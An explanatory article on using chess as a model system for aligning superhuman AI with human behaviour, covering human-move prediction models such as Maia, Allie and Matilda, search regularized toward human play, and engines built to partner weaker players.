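# Chess as a model system for aligning superhuman AI with human behavior

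## What does it mean to use chess as a model system for human-AI alignment?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, normally to win. Engines have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, yet people play more chess than ever, and websites store each position they face, the move they choose and how long they take to choose it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) proposes that these records make chess a good place to study the wider problem of how a machine that far exceeds people at some task can understand them well enough to work with them. The paper calls chess a model system, meaning a simple, well-measured setting that researchers study to learn about harder settings that share some of its features, much as geneticists use fruit flies.

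A game from the 2018 world championship illustrates the difficulty. Fabiano Caruana, playing Black, was a piece ahead of Magnus Carlsen but faced what looked like a fortress, a defensive set-up that cannot be broken. At Black's 68th move, the supercomputer Sesse showed a forced win that began with bishop to h4 and led to checkmate in 30 moves. Caruana did not see it, and the game was drawn. *World Chess Championship Game 6* (Klein, 2018) reports that the grandmaster Peter Svidler could not explain the whole win even with Sesse's analysis in front of him. Carlsen said, "I am not going to disagree with the computers, I just don't understand it."

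If somebody had whispered the bishop move to Caruana, he would probably still have drawn unless he also saw the idea behind it. Two moves later, the computer's line required him to put his own knight on g1, where it would have no way out. "No human can willingly trap his own knight like that," said the former world champion Garry Kasparov (Firstpost, 2018). Ordinary players have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the introduction to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) call it standard practice for people to adopt an engine's move and then find that they cannot follow it up, but they did not measure this.

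### Ratings, engines and winning chances

A rating estimates a player's strength from past results. It rises after a win, especially one against a much higher-rated player, and falls after a loss. On Lichess, the free website that supplied the games for the 2020 paper, the mean rating at that time was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 200-point lead corresponds to a win rate of roughly 75% for the stronger player. Some players on the site are 2600 points apart.

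A modern engine relies mainly on a policy and a value function. A policy is a rule or a neural network (a large adjustable formula that a computer fits to examples) that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A value function gives the expected result from a position, for instance counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected result depends on who plays the remaining moves and how, so the same position can have a different value when two grandmasters play it than when two beginners do.

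Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out how policy and value steer the search in one family of engines. The program starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree until it arrives at a position that it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program carries the result back up, averaging it into the score of every move on the path. Then it starts again. At each fork it takes the move with the highest sum

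Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation of everything examined so far behind that move, P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N counts the visits to the position at the fork, n counts the visits that went on to this move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. A move that the policy favours therefore gets early visits, and it stops getting them if its average turns out poor. After a certain number of rounds the engine plays the move with the most visits.

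Three engines recur in this research, and they differ mainly in where their judgement of positions comes from. Stockfish, which appeared in 2008, runs a very fast search that skips branches that can't affect its choice of move. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg could still describe its scoring as a set of rules written by human experts. Stockfish 16.1 replaced those rules entirely with neural networks, and the Stockfish team trained version 19, released in 2026, on positions scored by a strong network from Leela, the third engine. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of the game, played against itself, and used the results to train a network that suggests moves (policy) and evaluates positions (value). It examines positions far more slowly than Stockfish and relies on judging each one better. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that follows the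 AlphaZero design, so researchers can retrain its network on other data, such as human games.

Chess engines traditionally measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. This unit misleads human readers because, as Lichess explains, losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but hardly matters in a game that is already won or lost. Researchers therefore convert centipawns into win probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did so by counting how often players with a given evaluation went on to win in their Lichess data. A move's win-probability loss is how much it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated by a strong engine.

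The conversion again depends on who is playing. Lichess based its curve on games between players rated 2300, and a user's post on Lichess, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, argues that the curve understates how often grandmasters convert an advantage. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, with draws counted separately. An evaluation of "one pawn ahead" is thus a forecast for a particular kind of player, who may differ from the person reading it.

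### When the best move is bad advice

Forecasting for a particular reader requires a human model, which is a policy trained on human games to predict what a person of a given rating will play. A table of past games would not be enough, because most positions in real games occur only once. After four moves by each side, there are already hundreds of billions of possible positions, as Microsoft Research notes.

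A model of human play helps explain why an engine's best move can be bad advice for a human. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) uses π* for the policy of perfect play and π_H for the human's policy. An engine looks for the move *a* in position *s* that maximises Q^π*(*s*, *a*), the expected result if perfect play follows. The human will continue with π_H, so the relevant quantity for a single piece of advice is Q^π_H(*s*, *a*), the expected result if human play follows. Suppose one move wins by force, but a player would find the continuation only three times in ten and would otherwise lose. A quieter move leads to a draw with perfect play on both sides, and players of this level score 0.6 from it on average. The engine values the two moves at 1 and 0.5 and recommends the forced win, but the player's expected scores are 0.3 and 0.6,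 so the quieter move is better advice.

How fast do the chances shrink along a line of moves? Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, offers a simple calculation. Let Δ be the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and let Δ₀ stand for the smallest gap that a player can reliably notice. The probability of picking the better of the two is then

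p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

and the probability of getting a whole line right is the product of these terms, including the terms for the opponent's replies, which the player must foresee as well. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the best move is half a pawn better at every turn, a beginner finds it 62% of the time and an expert more than 99% of the time. Over four moves by each side, the beginner gets the entire line right about twice in a hundred attempts and the expert about 95 times.

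Barthelemy calculated these figures from a formula and did not test them with players, and his values for Δ₀ are rough estimates. The formula also rates a line as hardest when the two best moves are almost equally good, even though choosing the second-best move does the least harm then. It explains why most people can't follow long engine lines, but it doesn't estimate how many games they lose by trying.

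### Why people and stronger machines will go on working together

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expect people to hand some tasks over to machines, such as solving large systems of equations, but to stay involved in others even when machines do them better. These other tasks are the main reason human-AI alignment matters outside games. People may stay involved because the transition takes a long time, and they will collaborate with algorithms during it. They may also stay involved because regulations require human oversight of important decisions, or because they enjoy the activity, as chess players do. In all these cases an algorithm could assist or teach people, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that it approaches the task so differently from a person that its output may be hard to learn from or "even dangerous for humans to follow".

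The proposed remedy starts with matching human behaviour decision by decision, because equal average performance is too weak a test. A doctor and a program that each diagnose 90% of cases correctly may fail on entirely different patients, and such a program would not help predict which cases the doctor will miss. The same objection applies to the usual way of making a chess engine play at a human level, which is to limit how far ahead it searches. The limit makes the engine lose as often as a weaker person does, but it may not make the engine choose the same moves as that person. Before 2020, chess players had opinions about whether it did, but nobody had measured it.

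To answer such questions, the authors wanted a task that met three requirements. AI must already be superhuman at it, since otherwise a failure to imitate an expert might only mean that the AI was too weak. There must be a large number of recorded decisions, each with its full context and the action the person took. The people recorded must also range widely in skill, so that researchers can check a model against beginners and experts separately.

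Chess satisfies all of these conditions unusually well. The paper dates superhuman play to 2005 at the latest. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and Narayanan and colleagues put the Lichess database at over 7.5 billion games. Ratings measure players' skill, which spans one of the widest ranges in any game. The paper mentions medicine, law, hiring and lending as fields where similar questions have begun to arise but are difficult even to define precisely. A hospital does not usually have a skill rating for each doctor, or a program that can grade every decision immediately.

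However, the three requirements all concern what researchers can measure, so a setting could meet them and still be a poor guide to any other setting. Chess, for example, could meet them even if mistakes in chess didn't resemble mistakes in a hospital.

### From prediction to help

The argument for chess becomes easier to test if one breaks it into four steps, a division that the paper itself does not make:

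1. Predict what people of a given skill will do.
2. Foresee where they will go wrong.
3. Choose actions that they can follow up.
4. Carry the lesson to other domains.

The 2020 paper tested only the first two. For prediction, it introduced Maia, a model of human play based on Leela's design, which matched human moves more often than Stockfish or Leela did. For mistakes, it used separate networks trained to recognise positions in which a person was likely to blunder, defined as lowering one's win probability by 10 percentage points or more. Nobody in the study received advice or played alongside a machine partner. The paper's conclusion proposes other domains as future work.

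Even predicting human moves could have failed. Microsoft Research points out that human play might have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. No model could then have learned how an 1100-rated player errs, because the errors would have had no pattern. Patterns in errors also matter for teaching. In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Anderson complained that existing engines list every departure from machine-like precision and cannot identify which mistakes a player should work on.

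A model that predicts human moves well may still give poor advice. It can be right about most moves and wrong about the few that decide games, and because Q^π_H depends on a long run of future moves, small errors in the model can add up. It may also predict a blunder without identifying the earlier move that would have avoided the position. For the third step, Hamade and colleagues define an action as understandable to a weaker player if and only if that player can find an effective way to follow up on it. Researchers can test this by letting the weaker player take over and seeing who wins. The fourth step is still only the researchers' hope. Anderson said that the group wants to show that AI systems "can be easier to work with and learn from" if their designers have people in mind, and evidence for that has to come from outside chess.

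### Two meanings of "alignment"

In the 2020 paper, alignment means agreement between what a system does and what people do. The main measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played. Later chess research has kept this usage. Tang and colleagues put "human-AI alignment" in their title and test whether one network can predict moves accurately and coherently across ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, extend the idea to how long people think and when they resign. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reviews work on move prediction under the heading of human-AI alignment. *Chessformer* (2026) uses "human-compatible" instead, which is probably less confusing.

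AI safety researchers usually use "aligned" differently, to describe a system that pursues what its users or developers intend or, in a stricter sense, acts according to human values.

A model can be aligned with a player's behaviour without being aligned with her intentions. If a player rated 1100 leaves her queen where her opponent can take it for nothing, a model that predicted the move is aligned with her behaviour. But she didn't intend to lose the queen, so a system aligned with her intentions would have warned her. Stockfish recommends moves aimed at the result she wants, but it plays very little like her.

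Behavioural alignment can help a system serve a player's intentions, because an adviser with a good model of her mistakes can steer her away from positions she will mishandle. An opponent can use the same model to steer her into them. Chess also removes much of what makes intentions hard to serve, since the rules fix the goal and the system doesn't have to infer it. Experiments on human-like play are therefore relevant to alignment in the safety sense when the danger is that a system meant to help misjudges what people can do. Chess can also be useful for studying doubts about the system's own aims, but only through different experiments, with advisers that may deceive or supervisors weaker than the player they train.

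## Can one system play both well and like a human?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether an engine with limited search chooses the moves that a weaker person would choose. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, keeping only games in which both players belonged to the same bin, and drew 10,000 test games from each. They discarded the first ten half-moves, because players often know these by heart, and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because players short of time may play almost anything. This left about 500,000 positions per bin, and in each one a program had to predict the move that the human had played.

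Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15 half-moves, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Eight versions of Leela, which varied widely in strength, matched at most 46%. Maia, a model of human play, consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating bin. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%. Maia did worst when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, but even then it did as well as the best version of Leela.

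### Weakening an engine versus modelling people

High accuracy in predicting human moves doesn't by itself show that a program plays like people of a certain level. People often find the best move, and a strong engine matches them whenever they do. A better test is how the program's accuracy changes with the rating of the players it predicts. If a weakened engine played like someone rated 1200, it would match players near 1200 most often, and match others less often the further their ratings were from 1200 in either direction.

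No version of Stockfish behaved like this. At every search depth, it matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Stockfish did best on the 1900 bin both at depth 1, the shallowest search, with 39.1%, and at depth 15, with 41.1%. The depth-15 version was also better than the depth-1 version at predicting almost everyone, so the best version for predicting a beginner's moves would be one that plays far better than the beginner. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had nearly the same accuracy, although they differ a good deal in strength. Limiting the search therefore makes Stockfish win less often but hardly makes its moves more like those of any particular group of people.

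Leela's accuracy in matching human moves barely depended on the players' ratings. One version of middling strength matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The Maia networks did show the expected peaks. The network trained on 1100-rated players was most accurate on the 1200 bin (50.8%), the 1500 network on the 1700 bin (52.2%), and the 1900 network on its own bin (52.9%). The peaks are shallow and usually lie a little above the training level. Much of what a rating-specific model learns is common to all players. Any two Maias predicted the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, so even the networks for the weakest and strongest players in the study disagreed only about a third of the time.

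In the separate task of predicting blunders, exactly half of the positions had led to one. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% of the time when it also received the players' ratings, their clocks and an engine's evaluation. Predicting whether more than a tenth of the people who reached a common position would blunder there was easier, with 76.9% accuracy.

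Maia also differs from Leela in that it doesn't search. It plays the move with the highest probability under its policy. When the researchers let two of the Maia networks explore ten continuations before choosing, their accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Since search makes AlphaZero-style engines strong, strength and human likeness seemed to conflict in 2020.

### From 53% to 57%

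The nine original Maias were trained separately, so their predictions are inconsistent across ratings. In the same position, they may predict that a player rated 1300 finds the right move, a player rated 1400 misses it, and a player rated 1500 finds it again. This makes them awkward for teaching, because real players improve more steadily. Tang and colleagues built Maia-2 as a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original Maias. On the team's own test set of rapid games, Maia-2 predicted 53.25% of the human moves, averaged over three skill groups, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia.

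Allie, a system by Zhang and colleagues, treats a chess game as text in which each move is a word. It started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on 91 million blitz games. It predicts which move a person will play, how long they will think, and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. It resigned in 86.4% of positions where people had resigned and in 0.1% of positions where they had played on.

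Maia-3, which *Chessformer* introduced in 2026, again covers all ratings with one network. Its accuracy of 57.1% comes from the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues had put together, so researchers can compare it directly with several earlier models:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
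| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest published version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count doesn't explain the ranking. The smallest Maia-3 scores nearly as high as an Allie model with seventy times as many. Maia-2 scores lower here than on its own test set, perhaps partly because it learned from rapid games and this test uses blitz games.

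Some of the recent progress comes from giving the model more information about the game. Maia-2 receives only the current position, which is all that perfect play requires. But people follow plans, and their earlier moves give clues to those plans, so Maia-3 also receives the seven preceding positions. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) reports that adding the last 20 moves raised a model's accuracy by 5.24 points and that adding clock times raised it by another 2.38, to 55.23% on rapid games. However, the model scored only about 47.6% with the position alone, several points below what Maia-2 achieves with the same information on its own test set, so a better starting model might gain less.

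The highest figure so far also comes from a model that uses clock information. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added both players' remaining time, the time control and the pace of the last eight half-moves to the Chessformer design. On games from May 2026, with openings and time scrambles removed as in the tests of Maia-3, the new model matched 57.88% of human moves and Maia-3 matched 57.46%. With everything that such tests exclude put back, including very fast games, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. The two models learned from different data, so the clock information may not explain the whole difference. It does explain most of it when players have less than 5% of their time left. The new model led by 4.9 points in those positions, and the lead shrank by 4.3 points when the model was given clock readings from other positions.

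### What a 57% match shows about a player

Despite seven years of data and ever better networks, models still mispredict more than two moves in five, partly because people with the same rating don't all play the same move. If 60% of 1500-rated players would castle in some position and 40% would push a pawn, a model that estimated these percentages exactly could still match only 60% of the players. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy for chess as a whole, so it's hard to say whether 57% is close to the limit.

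Move-matching accuracy also ignores the model's confidence. Some researchers therefore add a second measure, which *UniMaia* (2026) calls expected accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the move the human played. This measure can reward overconfidence. In the castling example, a model that correctly assigns 60% and 40% has an expected accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, but a model that wrongly assigns 99% and 1% gets almost 60%. The usual remedy is log loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the move actually played. Lower is better, and the correct model scores 0.67 against 1.85 for the overconfident one. An adviser needs accurate probabilities. For example, a tutor who wants to warn a player about a tempting mistake needs to know that four players in ten would make it, even if it isn't the most common move.

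A good average can also hide the cases where a model is least reliable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model predicts moves better when one move clearly stands out, such as a simple recapture, and predicts bad moves less well than good ones. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, but blunders were still the hardest moves for it to predict.

A model can be almost as accurate as another overall and still predict too few human blunders under time pressure. Dziwniel and Lu trained two versions of the same network, one of them with the clock blanked out. Over all positions, their accuracy differed by only 0.73 points. In positions where the players had almost no time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time. When moves were sampled from each model's probabilities, the model with a clock blundered in 11.4% of these positions and the model without one in 9.5%. Giving the model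 with a clock a reading that showed plenty of time lowered its rate to 9.0% on the same positions.

A model of 1500-rated players also shows little about what sets one of them apart. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) extended Maia-3 with 32 numbers for each player, learned from that player's earlier games. This reduced log loss by 1.1% for club players, with the largest gains for the weakest, who have the most varied ways of choosing a reasonable move. The added numbers began to improve predictions after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games. Carlson notes that earlier work gained 4 to 5 points of accuracy by retraining a whole Maia on one person's games, but needed at least 5,000 games. People evidently have stable habits that their ratings don't capture, and it takes a lot of data to learn them fully.

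Finally, giving advice requires predicting many moves in a row. If a model is right 57.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict a player's next four moves correctly only about once in ten attempts. The errors are probably not independent, since forced sequences are easy to predict and quiet positions are hard. Still, matching 57% of moves is far from simulating a player's whole game. A correct prediction also doesn't show whether the player chose the move for the reasons a coach would assume or had no plan at all.

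### Anchoring search to human play

A network that only imitates experts' moves also fails to play at expert level. Zhang and colleagues tested Maia and the version of Allie without search against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated above 2400, Maia scored 12.5% and Allie 11.1%, although Allie received each opponent's rating and was meant to match it. Strong players calculate, and a network without search misses things they would have found. At lower levels, an imitator may outplay the people it imitates, because it averages out their individual mistakes.

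Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed to let the system search but to charge it for departing from human play. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a human model gives to move *a*, let Q(*a*) be the expected result after that move, and let π(*a*) be the probability with which the combined system will play it. The system chooses π to make the following as large as possible:

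Σ π(*a*) · Q(*a*) − λ · Σ π(*a*) · log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ, which is zero if the two agree and grows as π gives more probability to moves that people rarely play. λ sets the weight of the penalty for divergence. With a very high λ the system copies people, and with λ near zero it maximises its expected result.

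The best π has a simple form. At the maximum, it can't help to shift a little probability from one move to another, so the derivative of the whole expression with respect to π(*a*) must be the same for every move. That derivative is Q(*a*) − λ · log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)) − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · e^(Q(*a*)/λ)

where ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total over all moves, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the system starts from the human probability of each move and multiplies it by a bonus that grows with how good the move is.

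Suppose move A is slightly better than move B, with Q at 0.60 against 0.55, but people at this level nearly always play B, so τ is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. At λ = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's is (0.05/0.95) · e^0.5, or about 0.09, so the system plays A about 8% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the ratio is (0.05/0.95) · e^5, or about 7.8, so the system plays A about 89% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.017.

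If λ stays at 0.1 but B is a blunder with a Q of 0.10, the exponent is 5 again and the system plays A 89% of the time. A moderate λ therefore keeps people's preferences where they are harmless and overrides them where a lot is at stake. This helps to explain how one change could make a model both stronger and more human-like, because the moves it corrects are often ones that a good player would also have rejected after some thought. If people never consider a move (τ = 0), the system never plays it, however good it is.

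For chess, Jacob and colleagues put Maia's policy and value function into Leela's existing tree search. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this search approximately solves a problem of the same kind. The constant *c* in the search formula, which scales the policy's influence, serves as λ. Tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from τ to π, so it doesn't exactly follow the formula above. In the first example, with B at 0.55, it would give A about 9% and 81% instead of 8% and 89%. Jacob and colleagues say they haven't found the exact form of the penalty to be critical. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, they used the version derived here.

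With 50 rounds of search per move and a suitable *c*, every Maia model tested predicted human moves better than it did without search. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for the 1100-rated model, from 52.4% to 52.9% for the 1500 model, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for the 1900 model, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The gains were larger for stronger players, who seem to do more of what search does. Search also made the models play much better. With some settings, Maia with search won over 90% of games against Maia without it and still predicted human moves more accurately. However, both sides in these games chose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, which can make Maia without search blunder often.

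This contradicts the finding from 2020 that search harms prediction. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of settings from a standard engine. Their own results support this explanation, because search reduced accuracy when a small *c* gave too little weight to what people usually play. With *c* at 0.5, the accuracy of the 1100 network dropped to 47.4%.

### Tests against real opponents

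Jacob and colleagues did not have their system play against people, so they could only infer that it would match strong humans. Zhang and colleagues tested their system, Allie, in games against people. Allie's search imitates the way people think for a long time about some moves and play others at once. It explores an average of 50 continuations per move, with the number proportional to the predicted time a person would spend on that move. A comparison version always explored 50. In all, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against Allie and Maia.

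The researchers grouped the opponents by rating and worked out from the results how strong each system had been against each group. A system that adapts perfectly would perform at 1100 against opponents rated 1100 and at 2500 against those rated 2500. The mean gap is the average distance from that ideal, in rating points:

| System | Mean gap | Performance against 1100-rated | Performance against 2500-rated |
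|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search by expected thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Allie gained about 200 rating points against the strongest opponents by using the same amount of search where a person would use it. This did not make its play less human-like, since both searching versions matched 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search. Search improved matching only at ratings of about 2300 and above. Against 1100-rated players, it made Allie slightly too strong.

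The opponents' comments were mostly friendly. One praised Allie for making "human-reasonable moves", in contrast to the absurd mistakes of Stockfish at its lowest level. Others complained that it blundered late in the game, or that it thought for a long time when it had only one sensible move. The complaint about late blunders is hard to reconcile with the data, in which Allie's predictions get better towards the end of a game. The opponents all knew they were playing a program, which may have affected what they noticed. A test in which people don't know whether their opponent is human would be more convincing.

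### Using an engine's calculations to predict experts

Allie searches with a value function that it learned from human games, so it can only calculate as well as that function allows. Carlson's Matilda takes its calculations from a full-strength engine. Maia-3, which Carlson leaves unchanged, first proposes the 16 moves that it considers most likely. Stockfish then evaluates these 16 moves and no others. A small additional network compares the candidates and computes a correction δ for each one, and the final probability is

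π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · e^(δ(*a*))

This has the same form as the solution above, with δ(*a*) in place of Q(*a*)/λ. The formula of Jacob and colleagues always raises a move's probability when its value goes up. Matilda learns from human games how much weight to give the engine's evaluation, and the correction can be negative for an excellent move that people tend to miss. Before training, δ is zero everywhere, so Matilda's predictions are the same as Maia-3's. The restriction to 16 candidates matters little, because even players rated above 3000 choose one of them 99.7% of the time.

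In blitz games between such players, Matilda matched 66.1% of moves and Maia-3 matched 60.1%. The improvement shrinks quickly at lower ratings. Across blitz and rapid games, log loss fell by 21.9% above 3000, by 4.3% between 2800 and 2900, and by less than 1% between 2500 and 2800. Below 2500, Matilda predicts about as well as Maia-3. But Carlson did not supply engine evaluations for those games, so the result doesn't show whether evaluations would help predict ordinary players. The small gains Jacob and colleagues saw at 1100 suggest the evaluations wouldn't help much.

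Matilda also learned from more games by elite players than Maia-3 had, and this alone might have improved its predictions. To test whether the engine's evaluations helped, Carlson trained two otherwise identical versions on a smaller set of games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only half a percent. Adding the evaluations improved predictions by a further 2.3% at ratings between 2800 and 2900 and 9.6% above 3000. They helped most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical refutation and the human chose a different move. Evaluations from Leela worked about as well as Stockfish's up to a rating of 3000.

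Cheating could also explain why an engine predicts strong players well, since some of them may secretly use one. Engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players in the test at that level, but any cheats Lichess hadn't caught would still be there. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Go. Carlson built a version of Matilda for that game and tested it on professional games from 2014 and 2015, before engines could beat the best players. Search reduced log loss by 1.8% on those games and by 2.2% on professional games from 2025, but made practically no difference for amateurs. Experts therefore seem to agree with engines because they calculate moves themselves.

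This approach works best for very strong humans, because playing like them already means playing well. It can't produce a system that plays perfectly and also chooses the moves of an 1100-rated player, since in many positions these moves are different. The value of λ sets the trade-off between the two goals, and past a certain point every gain in strength makes the system less human-like.

### One architecture, two networks

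*Chessformer* examines whether the same kind of network can be used both to play well and to play like a human. The network takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares are related. Ordinary networks of this type relate squares mainly by distance. In chess, however, two opposite corners can be closely connected when a bishop stands on the diagonal between them and hardly connected once the bishop is gone. *Chessformer*'s network therefore computes the connections separately for each position.

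Maia-3 uses this design to predict human moves. The same design made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger than an older network of similar size did, and with the new network Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament. *Chessformer* concludes from this that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals".

The experiments support that claim for a network design but not for a single trained network. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and learned from games between people on Lichess. Leela's network has 191 million and learned from games Leela played against itself. Each is good at the task it was trained for, and nothing suggests that either could do the other's task. Combining both abilities still requires joining two components, as Matilda does with Maia-3 and Stockfish.

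## Can a strong engine adapt its play to a weaker partner?

A program that shares a game with a weaker player has to leave positions that the player can handle. It doesn't have to play like that player, and predicting human moves is only a way to find such positions. Hamade and colleagues built three chess programs that try to do this. They call the ability skill-compatibility, meaning how well a strong agent performs when a much weaker agent shares control with it.

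Researchers measure whether a strong engine can adapt to a weaker partner by letting the partner take over at any moment, without warning and without learning what the engine had planned. The team must still do well, so the engine's moves are valuable only to the extent that the weaker partner can follow them up.

Counting wins is easier than asking players whether they understand a move, but it doesn't distinguish a partner that grasps the plan from one that finds the right follow-up by habit.

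### Two team games

In both games that Hamade and colleagues used, two teams play each other, each with a strong senior and a weak junior. In Stochastic Tag Team, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. A senior whose plan needs four more moves has only a one-in-sixteen chance of playing all four itself, so it has to account for how the junior would continue.

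A sequence of coin tosses can favour White or Black, so the researchers played each sequence twice, with the teams swapping colours. They also drew the sequences for all seniors from the same set.

In the other game, Hand and Brain, which people also play for fun, the senior (the brain) names a type of piece and the junior (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. "Knight" is good advice if the hand sees the right knight move but may be terrible advice if it doesn't. In these experiments the hand sampled its move from its policy, so even a brain that knew the policy exactly couldn't be sure which move the hand would choose.

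In the main experiments, both teams had the same junior, the Maia network for 1100-rated players, so any lasting difference between the teams had to come from the seniors. The opposing senior was Leela, which examined 1,500 positions per move. The researchers estimated its rating at about 3050. They report results as a win share, which counts a draw as half a win, so two equal teams score 50% each.

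### Tree, Expector and Attuned

The first senior, Tree, combines Maia's network with the tree search that Leela uses. It explores the continuations that an 1100-rated player would consider and judges them by how such players' games tend to end. Jacob and colleagues had built nearly the same engine to predict the moves of strong humans. Tree uses no superhuman program and models every player in the game, including the opposing Leela, as similar to the junior. It therefore accounts for the junior's habits many moves ahead but may miss a reply that only a strong engine would find. In Hand and Brain, it chooses a move the same way and then names only the piece.

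Expector looks less far ahead and does so more exactly. In tag team, it takes five promising moves and considers the two half-moves that follow each of them, which are the other team's reply and its own team's next move. Either a senior or a junior may play each of these, which gives four equally likely patterns. Expector simulates all four with models of the other three players, has a brief Leela search estimate the chance of winning at the end of each, and averages the results. It then plays the move *m* with the highest value of

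¼ · Σ w(*m*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the four patterns and w is the estimated chance of winning.

Suppose it is comparing two moves, X and Y, with these invented chances:

| Who plays the next two half-moves | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing junior, then own senior | 80% | 66% |
| Opposing senior, then own senior | 70% | 64% |
| Opposing junior, then own junior | 40% | 60% |
| Opposing senior, then own junior | 30% | 58% |
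| Average | 55% | 62% |

X could be a sacrifice that works only if the right attacking move comes next. If seniors played every move, X would be better, at 70% against 64% for Y, and an ordinary engine would choose it. Expector chooses Y because there is an even chance that the junior will have to continue the attack.

In Hand and Brain, Expector computes the average chance of winning for each piece type over the moves the hand is likely to make with it. If the best knight move gives a 75% chance of winning, but the hand would find it only one time in five and otherwise play a knight move worth 40%, naming the knight is worth 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 40 = 47%. If the hand would choose evenly between two bishop moves worth 60% and 50%, naming the bishop is worth more, at 55%, even though the best knight move is stronger than any bishop move.

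Expector allows for weak play only over the next two half-moves in tag team, and only for the hand's own move in Hand and Brain. After that, it relies on Leela's estimate, which fits a game between strong engines. Hamade and colleagues also gave Expector exact copies of the juniors it would meet. No adviser to a person could have that advantage, so they treat Expector as a kind of gold standard.

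Attuned learns from experience instead of simulating its partner. The researchers had two identical teams of Leela and Maia play 10,000 games against each other and used 8,000 of them to train Leela's network further. Its value function learned how games turn out when a weak player makes some of the moves, and its policy learned from the moves of both players. They repeated this training eight times for tag team, and all eight versions beat Leela's team, with win shares between 53.5% and 56%.

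### Weaker engines, better partners

All three seniors did better with a weak partner than Leela did, and all three were much worse than Leela at ordinary chess:

| Senior | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and Brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (Hand and Brain version) |
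| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points for the team results of Tree, Expector and Attuned, and at most 1.5 percentage points for the other figures, so even the five-point leads are too large to be due to chance. By the usual rating formula, Expector is about 315 rating points weaker than Leela when each plays alone, but its tag team is about 120 rating points stronger than Leela's. Tree is at least several hundred rating points weaker than Leela, but is also a better partner than Leela in both games.

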